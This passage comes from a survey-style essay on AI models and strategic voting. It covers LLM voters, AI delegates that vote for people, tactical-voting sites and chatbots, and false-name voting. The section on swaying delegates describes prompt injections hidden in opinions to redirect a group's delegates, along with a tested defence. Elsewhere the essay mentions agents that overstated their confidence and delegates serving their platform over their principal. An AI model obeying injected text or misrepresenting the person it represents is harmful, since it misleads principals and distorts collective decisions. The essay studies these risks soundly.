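Either error would hurt the cautious manipulator described earlier, who changes its ballot only if the change cannot backfire. It could mistake a risky ballot for a safe one by inventing a missing preference, or overlook a chance to manipulate safely by missing a valid inference. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped Gemini recognize unanswerable questions about partial comparisons, but it made Claude choose that option even when an answer existed.

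### How prompts change the vote

Early experiments mostly measured how stable a model's choices were. In *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 each simulated 180 voters choosing among 24 city projects in Zurich. The researchers compared the results with the votes of 180 students. They scored the agreement between two collective rankings from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

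| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ballot format | Average agreement between the results of four formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. |
| Order of the list | Reversing it substantially reshuffled LLaMA-2's ranking. GPT-4 was more sensitive to reversed project numbers. |
| Persona | A description of each student's interests raised GPT-4's agreement with the students from 0.39 to 0.54. |
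| Temperature, a setting that controls randomness | Raising it from 1 to 1.5 made GPT-4's ballots much more varied, while agreement with the students fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. |

These shifts were not manipulation, because models without a persona had no assigned preferences to misrepresent. Personas also made GPT-4 favour its assigned district and interests more strongly than the students favoured theirs.

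Both models are now obsolete, but presentation also affects newer ones. When Du presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurant, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its recommendation in 15.2% of cases, compared with 8% when the prompt was repeated. In the matching experiments, GPT-5.2 misreported more often when the places were jobs than when they were schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was identical. Perhaps the model associates job markets with competition, but Hoshino and colleagues did not test this.

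Direct instructions have a much larger effect than such changes in wording. In cases where the two rules disagreed, Du's models always recommended an option when users left it to them to decide how to weigh the users' conflicting preferences, but almost never did when users told them not to decide this. An instruction to vote tactically might be equally effective at making a model try, but whether it tries is only the first of the four questions. Some models may refuse to vote at all. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025), some models would not answer when asked to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing candidate.

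### Whether an insincere ballot is a lie

Developers train models to be honest, which might make them vote sincerely. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, including high standards of honesty, and plays a crucial role in training them. Whether those standards rule out tactical voting depends on whether a ballot is a statement about the voter's preferences.

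A plurality ballot is hard to see as a statement of the voter's preferences, and Dowding and van Hees did not consider a Nader supporter's vote for Gore a lie. A ranking is closer to such a statement, especially if the instructions ask for the voter's true order of preference. Burying a strong rival at the bottom of a Borda ballot would then be a false answer to a direct question.

What the participants have agreed to also matters. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi's commentary on the constitution, describes a personal code of honesty that allows falsehoods everyone has accepted in advance, as players of the board game Diplomacy do. The same reasoning covers an election in which all sides expect tactical ballots, but not a committee that asks its members for their honest rankings or a pre-election poll, which is meant to find out what people think. By this standard, the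 agents that overstated their confidence did something worse than a voter who abandons a favourite candidate with no chance of winning.

A model can therefore be completely honest and still vote tactically under plurality. Training it to treat every insincere ballot as a lie would prevent tactical voting but would harm the person it represents, as in the election with Orange, Green and Blue.

The organizers of a vote could instead require voters to confirm on the ballot that their ranking is their true order of preference. An insincere ranking would then be a false statement, and an honest model would have a reason not to submit it. Researchers could easily extend the oracle benchmark to compare ballots with and without this confirmation. The comparison would have to include the strategic prompt, because a user who wants to win can tell the agent to ignore the request for a sincere ranking.

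## AI agents that vote on behalf of people

A delegate is an AI agent that votes on behalf of a person, who is its principal. The principal may be a citizen, an investor in a fund, or a member of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members vote with blockchain tokens. The delegate has to learn what its principal wants, predict the principal's view on a question the two may never have discussed, and turn that prediction into a ballot. It then casts the ballot or proposes it for approval. A delegate can vote without its principal knowing that a vote is taking place, which a tool that only gives tactical advice cannot do.

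Delegating a vote to an AI agent creates a second opportunity for strategic behaviour. The person can misstate their preferences to the agent, and the agent can misstate the person's preferences on the ballot.

### From voting avatars to working delegates

In *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, Grandi (2018) proposed "voting avatars" as a remedy for low turnout in direct democracy. When Madrid let its citizens vote online on plans for a major square, only 8% of eligible voters took part. Grandi imagines a citizen, Sylvia, whose avatar learns from her emails, her conversations and the votes she still casts herself. It follows each day's debates, votes on her behalf and explains its choices. Sylvia can also set how strategically it votes, but she has left this setting off, and most of her friends say they have too.

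César Hidalgo proposed a similar system in the same year and called it augmented democracy. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Gudiño-Rosero explains that a citizen who votes for a party has to accept all of its policies, whereas a personal agent could vote on each policy separately. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen such an agent and letting it vote on every law.

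Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public platform on which delegates already do much of this work:

1. The delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views.
2. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient.
3. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that delegates have proposed as the group's common position. It may also propose one of its own.
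4. The platform picks the winning statement by the Schulze method, which is a Condorcet method.

Users can edit anything their delegate has written, and a weekly email shows them a contribution that may misrepresent them. By May 2026, the platform's 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

AI delegates may be easier to introduce in shareholder votes than in politics. Investors in mutual funds usually leave the voting to the fund's managers. Some managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI delegate that estimates the probability that the investor would support a proposal. The fund would weight each probability by the investor's share of the fund and add up the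 results.

Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and their delegates estimate that they have a 55%, 20% and 10% chance of supporting a proposal, respectively. Support weighted by ownership is 40%, so a fund that follows the majority votes no. Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each investor's probability to a yes or a no first. The largest investor then counts as a full yes and the other two as no, so support rises to 60% and the fund votes yes based on the same predictions.

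### How accurately delegates represent people

Gudiño-Rosero tested how well language models predict individual political choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates. Gudiño-Rosero trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, sex, education and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat a rule that assumes left-wing voters always prefer the left-wing candidate's policies and conservatives always prefer the other candidate's.

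All six models' predictions were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for college graduates than for non-graduates. Some predictions also depended on which policy the prompt listed first. These models are now old and had very little information about each person, so a current delegate that has interviewed the person it represents should do better.

Newer models are more accurate, but they still predict some groups' votes poorly. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to predict how almost 11,000 survey respondents had voted in three American presidential elections. Close to 85% of the individual predictions were correct, but the predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

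When AI agents vote on people's behalf, their errors cancel out only if they go in both directions. Suppose 520,000 people support a proposal and 480,000 oppose it. If the agents misread a random 15% of each side, they cast about 514,000 votes in favour, and the proposal still passes. If they misread only 5% of the supporters and none of the opponents, they cast 494,000 votes in favour, and it fails. In the second case, the agents vote correctly for more than 97% of people but still produce the wrong result.

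Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer did not help, because repetition does not remove a consistent mistake. Instructions to be fair did not help either, and could double the error for a group. Withholding some information about the voter did help. Withholding gender cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, and withholding education cut Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%. But withholding race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40%, probably because race predicts how Americans vote better than gender or education does.

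Qi and colleagues excluded respondents who had not voted, because there was no vote to compare with the prediction. Yet supporters hope that delegates will represent exactly these people. Fulay and colleagues suggest that delegates might vote as investors would if they had more time and knowledge. Nobody can observe such a vote either, so it is hard to tell whether a delegate has predicted it correctly.

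Delegates also make people look more alike than they are. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models imitating individual consumers varied less than the consumers did in their judgments of fairness, and that the models' views on regulation followed ideology too closely. On the Habermolt platform, Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes scored 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic scored 0.649, though only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

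Users can correct such mistakes but rarely do. Only 8 of the 91 users with a delegate hosted by Habermolt had ever revised an opinion. Correcting the delegate's notes doesn't change its past contributions, so the user has to find and edit each one separately, which takes more work the more the delegate has done.

### Whether a delegate should vote tactically

The argument for tactical voting is that delegates owe their principals loyalty. Lavi compares employing a delegate to hiring a lawyer, who is expected to use every legitimate means to help the client. In the election with Orange, Green and Blue, sincere delegates would have let Blue win, although all eight majority voters liked Blue least. A principal who could have voted tactically in person would have reason to complain. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* points out that a model may vote sincerely by default even when manipulation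 would benefit the voter, so delegates could produce such a result without anyone intending it.

However, a sincere ballot is easier for the principal to check. Sylvia can compare it with her own opinions, but to judge a tactical ballot she would also need to know how the delegate expected others to vote. Tactical voting also relies on the parts of the principal's ranking that the delegate probably knows least about. Suppose a delegate is sure that its principal likes c best but only 60% sure that the principal prefers b to a. If a and b are the front-runners, a sincere vote for c won't affect the result, while a vote for b has a 40% chance of helping the candidate the principal likes least.

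Tactical delegates also create inequality if only some people have them. In the nine-voter example under Borda, a delegate that buries b for one supporter of a makes a win instead of b. A supporter of b with an equally good delegate could reverse this by ranking c above a, which leaves b with 10 points and a with 9, but one whose delegate always votes sincerely loses. Giving everyone the same tactical software could instead elect c, as in the earlier version of this example.

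Delegates can give some groups more influence than others even if none of them votes tactically. Suppose 100 people want a proposal to pass and their delegates vote correctly 90% of the time. On average, those delegates cast 90 votes in favour and 10 against. Another 150 people want it to fail, but their delegates vote correctly only 70% of the time, so on average they cast 105 votes against and 45 in favour. The proposal then passes by 135 votes to 115, even though most people oppose it. Gudiño-Rosero's models predicted liberals and graduates more accurately, so those groups would have had this kind of advantage.

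Grandi's setting lets each principal decide whether their delegate votes strategically. This accommodates different views about honesty but favours people who understand when to turn the setting on. An organizer could instead require every delegate to vote sincerely, but that would remove the inequality only if principals told their delegates their true preferences.

### Misinforming one's own delegate

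If a trusted mediator acts for each person exactly as that person would have acted, nobody has a reason to lie to it. This idea underlies the revelation principle, a standard result in the theory of designing auctions and elections. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) asks when people also have no reason to lie to an AI delegate, which may not act as they would.

A principal can influence the result only through the instructions, and each set of instructions leads the delegate to take some action. The most a principal can gain by lying is therefore the difference between the best result that any instructions could produce and the result of honest instructions. Dube calls this difference the delegate's within-range regret, and honest instructions are optimal exactly when it is zero.

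In the plurality election with three voters, candidate a wins if voter 3 votes for its favourite, c, but voter 3 can elect b by voting for b instead. Suppose voter 3's utilities are 10 for c, 6 for b and 0 for a.

| Voter 3's delegate | Result of honest instructions | Best result from any instructions | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| submits the ranking it receives | a (0) | b (6) | 6 |
| finds the best ballot for the ranking it receives | b (6) | b (6) | 0 |
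| always votes for a | a (0) | a (0) | 0 |
| finds the best ballot, but must put the stated favourite first | a (0) | b (6) | 6 |

If the delegate submits whatever ranking it receives, instructing it is the same as filling in the ballot, so voter 3 should claim to like b best. If the delegate looks for the best ballot itself, voter 3 can be honest, and the delegate does the manipulating by voting for b. The delegate that always votes for a also gives voter 3 no reason to lie, but only because it ignores what voter 3 tells it.

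The last row shows the effect of a ban on tactical ballots. Voter 3 can get around the ban by falsely telling the delegate that b is its favourite. The lie is then in the instructions instead of the ballot, and the organizers see a ballot that matches the instructions.

Dube proves a general version of this for restrictions on delegates. If a restriction prevents the delegate from getting an honest principal the best result, but other instructions could still achieve it, then honesty is not optimal. In one of Dube's examples, a buyer's best bid at an auction is half the item's value to the buyer, but a safety rule limits the delegate to 40% of the value the buyer reports. The buyer can get the best bid by overstating the value by 25%. Dube also imposed a cap on language models from five providers and found that honest reporting earned less than the maximum possible profit with every model.

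The vote on the shareholder proposal has a similar weakness. If the fund adds up probabilities, the investor with 60% of the fund can raise support from 40% to 67% by convincing its delegate that the investor is certain to support the proposal. If the fund rounds each investor's probability first, the investor gains nothing by exaggerating once its delegate correctly predicts a yes. However, rounding discards information about how sure the delegates are, and Qi and colleagues point out that a tiny change in a prediction near 50% can then flip an investor's whole vote.

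### When delegates react to one another

People may still have an incentive to lie to their delegates even if the delegates always find the best ballot. The delegates and the voting rule together turn the principals' instructions into a winner, so we can treat the whole system as a single voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that some principal can gain by misinforming its delegate under some combination of preferences, unless the system uses chance or is one of the theorem's exceptions.

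Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied people who use learning agents to play a game many times. Each agent adjusts its actions until no fixed action would have done much better against the others' play. A person can still gain by lying to their own agent, because the other agents are learning too and the lie can change what they learn.

In one example, two firms' agents decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost honestly, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If firm 1 instead tells its agent that a unit costs 3/8, the agent raises production to 1/4, the rival's agent cuts production to 1/8 in response, and firm 1's profit rises to 1/32. But firm 2 has the same incentive to understate its cost. In equilibrium, both firms report a cost of 2/5 and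 each earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest.

The same thing can happen when delegates revise their ballots repeatedly. In the earlier example with three agents, whose principals rank the candidates a-c-b, b-c-a and c-b-a, the winner depends on whether agent 2 first switches to c or agent 3 first switches to b. Principal 3 can remove this uncertainty by lying to agent 3 and claiming to prefer a to b. Agent 3 then never switches to b, so agent 2 switches to c, and c wins. But if principal 2 also lies, claiming to prefer a to c, neither agent switches and a wins, which is the worst result for principals 2 and 3.

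Whether honesty is best thus depends on the combination of delegate and voting procedure. In auctions, changing the type of delegate can reverse the answer. Dube shows that if a delegate simply bids the value its principal reports, honesty is best when the winner pays the second-highest bid but not when the winner pays its own bid. Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite for learning agents.

### Telling a delegate only part of the truth

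People may also tell their delegates too little, because explaining themselves takes time and means giving up some privacy. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models this as a game between two people, Alice and Bob. The decision is a point on a line, such as how sociable a weekend activity should be, and each person wants it to be as close as possible to the point they prefer. Each chooses how much to reveal to a delegate, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

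The delegate starts from a default view, which represents what the model assumes about people in general. After a person reveals an amount α, its expected estimate of their preference is

λ(α) × true preference + (1 − λ(α)) × default,

where the weight λ(α) rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The decision is the average of the two delegates' estimates. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus the cost of revealing information. This cost grows without limit as α approaches 1, so nobody ever reveals everything.

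The table shows the Nash equilibrium in three cases, with the default at 0. It uses the functions from Chen and colleagues' numerical examples, λ(α) = α and a cost of −ln(1 − α).

| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision by delegates | Decision if both take part directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 81% | nothing | 1.2 | 2 |

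The main result is that people who disagree reveal more about their preferences than people who agree. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3, each has to counter the other's influence. If both want 3, each relies partly on the other to explain their shared preference, and the decision is 2.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the two people's combined distance loss is never smaller with delegates than when they take part directly. Delegates can still be worthwhile if taking part directly is burdensome enough. In the second row, they leave Alice and Bob better off only if that burden is more than about 2.1 for each of them, on the same scale as their losses.

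One person can gain even when the pair as a whole loses. In the third row, Bob reveals nothing and gets a decision of 1.2, much closer to his preferred 1 than the 2 he would have got by taking part. He benefits because his views are close to the model's default, while Alice has to work to move her delegate away from it. The default affects the decision almost as another voter would, and whoever trains the model influences that default. People with unusual opinions would have to put in more effort to get the same representation.

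The model allows people to withhold information but not to lie. Under a rule that averages votes, people would have a reason to lie if they could. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants 1, and both could state any number without penalty, Alice could claim to want 5 and move the average from 2 to 3. The median rule would remove this incentive in a group with an odd number of members, as long as their delegates reported faithfully.

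### Swaying many delegates at once

An outsider may find it easier to influence delegates than to persuade the people they represent. Lavi worries that delegates would get most of their information from digital media, where false or extreme material could reach all of them quickly. Habermolt's delegates can read every opinion in a discussion before ranking the statements, so one opinion containing hidden instructions could reach every participant's delegate.

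Attackers can use such instructions, known as prompt injections, to amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect a group's consensus. Gudiño-Rosero simulated these attacks on a language model that writes consensus statements, using opinions from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom. The attacks' success depended on how opinions were distributed and on the rhetorical style of the attack. Gudiño-Rosero also tested a defence that combined software that detects injections, a structured format for opinions, and further training of the model.

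Even a low success rate could matter. If an attack changed the votes of 1% of a million delegates, it would move 10,000 votes, ten times the threshold size for a coalition in an open race. The attacker would not need to recruit any of the affected voters, and most of them would probably never notice.

If thousands of principals rely on the same model, an update to it could change all their votes overnight, even without an attack. Fulay and colleagues compare this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs worsened a fall in share prices by reacting in similar ways. Reliance on one model also gives the company that runs the delegates a power that no single voter has. Dube notes that a delegate operated by a platform may serve the platform rather than its principal, and that certifying a delegate's loyalty remains an open problem.

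Using different models may not make delegates' opinions more independent. Some Habermolt users ran their own delegates outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, but those delegates' opinions were as similar to one another (0.747) as those of the platform's own delegates. Interviewing people about each topic produced more varied opinions, but it takes up the time delegates were meant to save.

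## Tactical voting advice from websites and chatbots

A tactical voting site tells people which candidate to support to keep another from winning, but they still cast the ballot themselves. Such sites are well established in Britain, where each constituency elects one member of parliament by plurality and often has three or more serious contenders. Many voters there don't know which parties are the main contenders locally. According to LabourList's *Tactical voting helped Labour to win, but it can’t rely on it* (2025), only 13% of Green voters and 33% of Reform UK voters could name the top two parties in their constituency, and the other main parties' voters fell in between.

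### How a site chooses its recommendation

The simplest way to produce tactical voting advice is to look at the last election's results. Hanretty's *Tactical voting advice sites* describes four sites that advised opponents of Brexit in the 2019 general election. One of them, tactical.vote, usually recommended whichever non-Conservative candidate had done best in 2017.

Two others, including Best for Britain's GetVoting, began with a large national poll. Even a poll of 20,000 people reaches only about 30 in each constituency, so these sites used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). This method estimates how people of each age, sex, education and voting history will vote in different kinds of constituency, then counts how many such people live in each one. Suppose the model estimates that 50% of young graduates and 30% of everyone else will vote Labour. If a quarter of a constituency's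 voters are young graduates, its estimate for Labour there is 35%. Each site then picked the best-placed challenger in each constituency, and visitors entered their postcode to see the recommendation.

By the 2024 election, GetVoting's recommendations also took into account where each party was campaigning and how strong its local organization was. Best for Britain (2024) reports that GetVoting made 451 recommendations, and none in 179 constituencies where an acceptable party was comfortably ahead. In four English constituencies, GetVoting recommended a party that was campaigning harder there instead of the one its own poll favoured, and three of those four candidates won.

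It also overruled the poll in 21 Scottish constituencies, backing Labour over the Scottish National Party to get more pro-European members on the government's side. Someone who only wanted to keep the Conservatives out had no reason to follow this advice. Election Polling's *Tactical Voting* avoids imposing such aims by asking users to rank the parties first.

### One constituency, four kinds of advice

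Suppose 20,000 Conservative supporters, 16,000 Labour supporters and 14,000 Liberal Democrat supporters vote in a constituency. Every Labour and Liberal Democrat supporter prefers the other party's candidate to the Conservative.

| Advice | Conservative | Labour | Liberal Democrat | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 | Conservative |
| vote Labour; 30% of opposition voters follow | 20,000 | 20,200 | 9,800 | Labour |
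| vote Liberal Democrat; 30% follow | 20,000 | 11,200 | 18,800 | Conservative |
| two sites disagree; 15% follow each | 20,000 | 15,700 | 14,300 | Conservative |

In the third row, a poll wrongly puts the Liberal Democrats ahead of Labour. More voters switch than in the second row, but the Liberal Democrats start with fewer votes than Labour and still lose. If 40% followed the same mistaken advice, the Liberal Democrats would win by 20,400 votes to 20,000, so a large enough following can make up for choosing the weaker challenger. In the last row, the two sites' followers almost cancel each other out.

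Polls often get the runner-up wrong. Best for Britain checked four MRP polls from June 2024 against the election results. The polls were right about the winner in 79–88% of constituencies but right about the runner-up in only 53–67%. Where the Conservatives are ahead, a tactical voter trying to defeat them needs to know who is second.

The polling error behind tactical voting advice can be very large. According to LabourList's *Tactical voting website says vote Labour in Bristol Central and Sheffield Hallam* (2024), the poll GetVoting used gave Labour 56% in Bristol Central and the Greens 24%. GetVoting recommended Labour, and the Greens won. Best for Britain counts this as one of six wrong recommendations out of 451. But it counts a recommendation as wrong only if a different opposition party won, so this count can miss a poor choice of challenger in seats the Conservatives held.

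### When the sites disagree

*Splitting the Tactical Vote?* (Nicholls and Hayton, 2020) argues that even accurate sites may do more harm than good. Tactical voters have to choose the same candidate without talking to one another, and the last election's result gives them an obvious choice. A poll-based site is useful only when it recommends someone else, but its advice then splits the tactical vote between those who follow it and those who rely on the old result. In 2019, only 6% of voters used tactical voting websites, while almost half of voters in marginal constituencies could name the two strongest parties at the previous election.

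The sites also contradicted one another. The blogger Jon Worth found that four of them differed in 125 of 632 constituencies. In Finchley and Golders Green, three of the five main sites backed the Liberal Democrats and two made no recommendation. The Liberal Democrats had won only 7% there in 2017, against 44% for Labour. The Liberal Democrats rose to second place with 32%, but Labour kept 24% and the Conservatives won with 43%.

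The result was closer in Kensington, which Labour was defending. Labour and the Conservatives had each won 42% there in 2017, and the Liberal Democrats 12%. GetVoting first recommended the Liberal Democrat and later switched to Labour. The Conservatives beat Labour by 150 votes, while the Liberal Democrats took 21%. Labour would have kept the seat if 151 of those Liberal Democrat voters had chosen it instead, but Nicholls and Hayton do not know how many people the original advice influenced.

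### How many votes and seats the advice changes

The best evidence that people follow the advice comes from Hanretty. He compared constituencies where GetVoting's model put the Liberal Democrats just ahead of the next anti-Brexit party with those where it put them just behind. The two groups should otherwise be similar, but the Liberal Democrats usually received the site's endorsement only in the first. The endorsement raised their vote share by about 4.5 percentage points, around twice the advantage of already holding the seat. Mark Pack's *Did tactical voting sites benefit the Liberal Democrats?* quotes Hanretty's first estimates, which were 5 points for GetVoting (95% confidence interval 4 to 6) and 2.6 points for a rival site, Remain United (1.1 to 4.1).

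This shows that the advice influences some voters, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Nicholls and Hayton. The extra votes help tactical voters only if they go to the stronger challenger, and in these constituencies the model gave little indication of which one that was.

Claims about seats are much weaker. Best for Britain says that more than 800,000 people followed its advice in 2019 and that the advice helped Labour win six seats. For 2024, it estimates that tactical voting lost the Conservatives 91 seats. In its post-election survey, 18.7% of Labour's voters said they had voted tactically, so it removed roughly that share of Labour's vote in each of the party's target constituencies. In the Cities of London and Westminster, this cuts Labour from 39.0% to 31.5%, just below the Conservatives' 32.1%. It did the same for the Liberal Democrats, with a larger deduction.

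However, the same survey found that 7.9% of Conservative voters had also voted tactically, and Best for Britain deducted nothing from the Conservatives in these constituencies, so its estimate is too high. Its claim that GetVoting was instrumental in 21 of the victories rests largely on page views. In Poole, for example, Labour won by 18 votes and the constituency's page had 4,690 views, but page views don't measure how many people changed their vote. *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, by Miori and Green, confirms that tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats increased where voters thought the race was competitive. This is some support for the general effect, but not for Best for Britain's estimate or the figure of 21 victories.

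Parties have a motive to imitate a trusted adviser. Before the February 2026 by-election in Gorton and Denton, a poll reported by The London Economic put the Greens on 33%, Reform UK on 29% and Labour on 26%, and tactical.vote advised opponents of Reform to vote Green. JOE's *Greens accuse Labour of inventing fictitious tactical voting group* describes a Labour leaflet that quoted advice to vote Labour from "Tactical Choice", an organization that apparently did not exist. A later poll, published by Byline Times (2026), put the Greens and Labour on 28% each and Reform on 27%. Full Fact's *Labour by-election bar chart fails to show poll put them level with* reports that Labour left the Greens out of a bar chart of this poll. The Greens won fairly comfortably, though *Tactical voting by Greens and Lib Dems could be key to Labour* reports no sign of widespread tactical voting.

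### Vote swapping

Tactical votes also make a result harder to interpret. After the 2017 election, Mullin complained in *Outsourcing democracy to an algorithm* that over 80% of the population had backed a hard Brexit, judging by the Labour and Conservative manifestos, even though 30% of people in one poll had considered voting tactically to stop it.

Vote-swapping sites pair voters in different constituencies so that both can vote where it might matter without changing either party's national total. For example, a Liberal Democrat supporter in a seat where only Labour can beat the Conservatives agrees to vote Labour, and a Labour supporter in a seat where only the Liberal Democrats can beat them agrees to vote Liberal Democrat. Because the ballot is secret, neither voter can check that the other kept the agreement, so a dishonest participant can collect promises from others without keeping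 their own.

The main legal test came from the 2000 American presidential election, when websites arranged vote swaps between supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states and supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. California's secretary of state threatened one site with prosecution, and it shut down. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected the sites and the swaps. The court distinguished swapping from vote buying because the participants gain nothing except a better chance of the election result they want. The ruling is binding only in the western states under that court. In Britain, the site Swap My Vote has operated openly at several general elections.

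### Matching voters to parties by policy

Voting advice applications, such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, the best-known ones in the Netherlands, show users which party best fits their political views, regardless of its chances. In the constituency above, such an application would recommend the Liberal Democrats to a Liberal Democrat supporter, so it helps people vote sincerely. Sincere voting makes more sense in the Netherlands than in Britain, because Dutch seats are shared out in proportion to votes and a small party can win some.

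Utrecht University's *Hulp bij de stemhulp* says that people who have used these applications feel better informed and are more likely to vote. However, users may already have been more interested in the election, and higher turnout does not show how many people changed parties. Hanretty's comparison measures the effect of tactical advice on party choice much more directly.

### What chatbots recommend

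A chatbot can give either kind of advice, depending on what the user asks. In a Dutch survey described by AlgoSoc, 17% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots' voting advice before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for advice (Euronews, 2025). According to its press release, *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%.

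Fifteen parties held seats, so if every profile had led to its own party, these two would have come first in about 13% of cases. Popularity does not explain the difference, since Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) put their combined support in the polls at 36%. Steering supporters of smaller parties to these two would not be good tactical advice either, given how the Dutch allocate seats.

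The Dutch regulator later repeated the exercise for municipal elections. The chatbots systematically overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) also describes favouritism towards certain parties in Denmark.

Which party benefits seems to depend on the question. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a test in which the user asked what would be good for the Netherlands. ChatGPT mentioned the progressive party D66 three-quarters of the time, Grok usually recommended the conservative-liberal VVD, and Gemini changed its advice, partly because of earlier chats. Microsoft's Copilot gave no recommendation because it is not allowed to express a preference, so companies evidently set different limits. A Dutch minister told parliament, in answers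 published in the official gazette Officiële Bekendmakingen, that talks with chatbot providers had begun and that the government might help safeguard reliability and transparency.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested how well chatbots explain voting procedures for the 2026 American midterm elections. They asked six models 15 ordinary questions and five leading questions about disputed claims, for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. All six models rejected most of the false claims, and none endorsed more than 4% of them in English.

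The models did worse on the ordinary questions. In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% could have seriously misled a voter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once and chose states where the rules had changed or were in dispute, so these rates probably overstate the errors in a typical state.

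Neither this study nor the Dutch authority's test measured tactical advice, which depends even more on recent local information. DeepSeek's model relied on past election cycles in 20% of its English answers. A tactical adviser with the same weakness could recommend the wrong party, because the strongest challenger can change within weeks. In the constituency of York Outer, GetVoting recommended the Liberal Democrats in October 2019 and Labour in November. Labour finished 13 points ahead of the Liberal Democrats.

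### The adviser as coordinator

An adviser with many followers overcomes the main obstacle to tactical voting, which is that one ballot almost never changes the result. In a constituency with 50,000 voters, the 4.5 points that Hanretty measured amount to 2,250 votes, about ten times the threshold size for a coalition in an open race. The followers don't need to know one another or prefer the same party. Following the advice is sensible for each of them as long as they expect the others to follow it too.

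This works only if they all receive the same advice. Suppose that, in the constituency above, 30% of opposition voters follow a chatbot instead of a website, and it recommends Labour to 60% of them and the Liberal Democrats to the rest. Labour then gets 16,600 votes and loses by 3,400. To elect the Labour candidate, the chatbot would have to recommend Labour to about 98% of its followers. A chatbot whose advice shifts with a user's earlier conversations, as Gemini's did, would not be that consistent, even if each answer sounded reasonable. Researchers testing tactical advice should therefore ask the same question many times, from accounts with different histories, and check whether the answers are consistent as well as correct.

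A chatbot that gave consistent advice to millions of users could coordinate votes better than any of the British sites, but its mistakes or biases would be harder to spot. GetVoting's recommendation in Kensington was public, so critics attacked it immediately and the site later changed it. A chatbot gives its advice in private, so an outsider would have to question it about every constituency to find out which candidates its advice favored.

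## Voting under false names in online polls, petitions and consultations

In false-name voting, which computer scientists also call a Sybil attack, one actor casts several votes under different identities. One person can cast 2,250 votes this way in an online poll that asks only for an email address, whereas to move that many votes a tactical adviser needs 2,250 people to follow the advice.

False-name voting differs from misreporting preferences because it falsifies the number of voters, and every ballot can still be sincere. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one voter prefers A and two prefer B. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, so the A supporter gains nothing by voting for B. But by casting two more votes for A under false names, this voter can make A win by three votes to two.

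Computational hardness and secrecy offer little protection against voting under false names. The manipulator casts the obvious ballot many times, which requires no difficult computation, and if it can't forecast the other votes, it can simply cast more than enough. Some strategyproof rules also fail. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that one person can move a product's median rating to almost any value by rating it often enough. If one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome, a voter can improve its odds by submitting more ballots.

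### How little a safe rule can respond to votes

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter can gain by using more than one identity. Conitzer and Yokoo describe such a rule for two options, called the unanimity rule. If all votes are for the same option, that option wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides.

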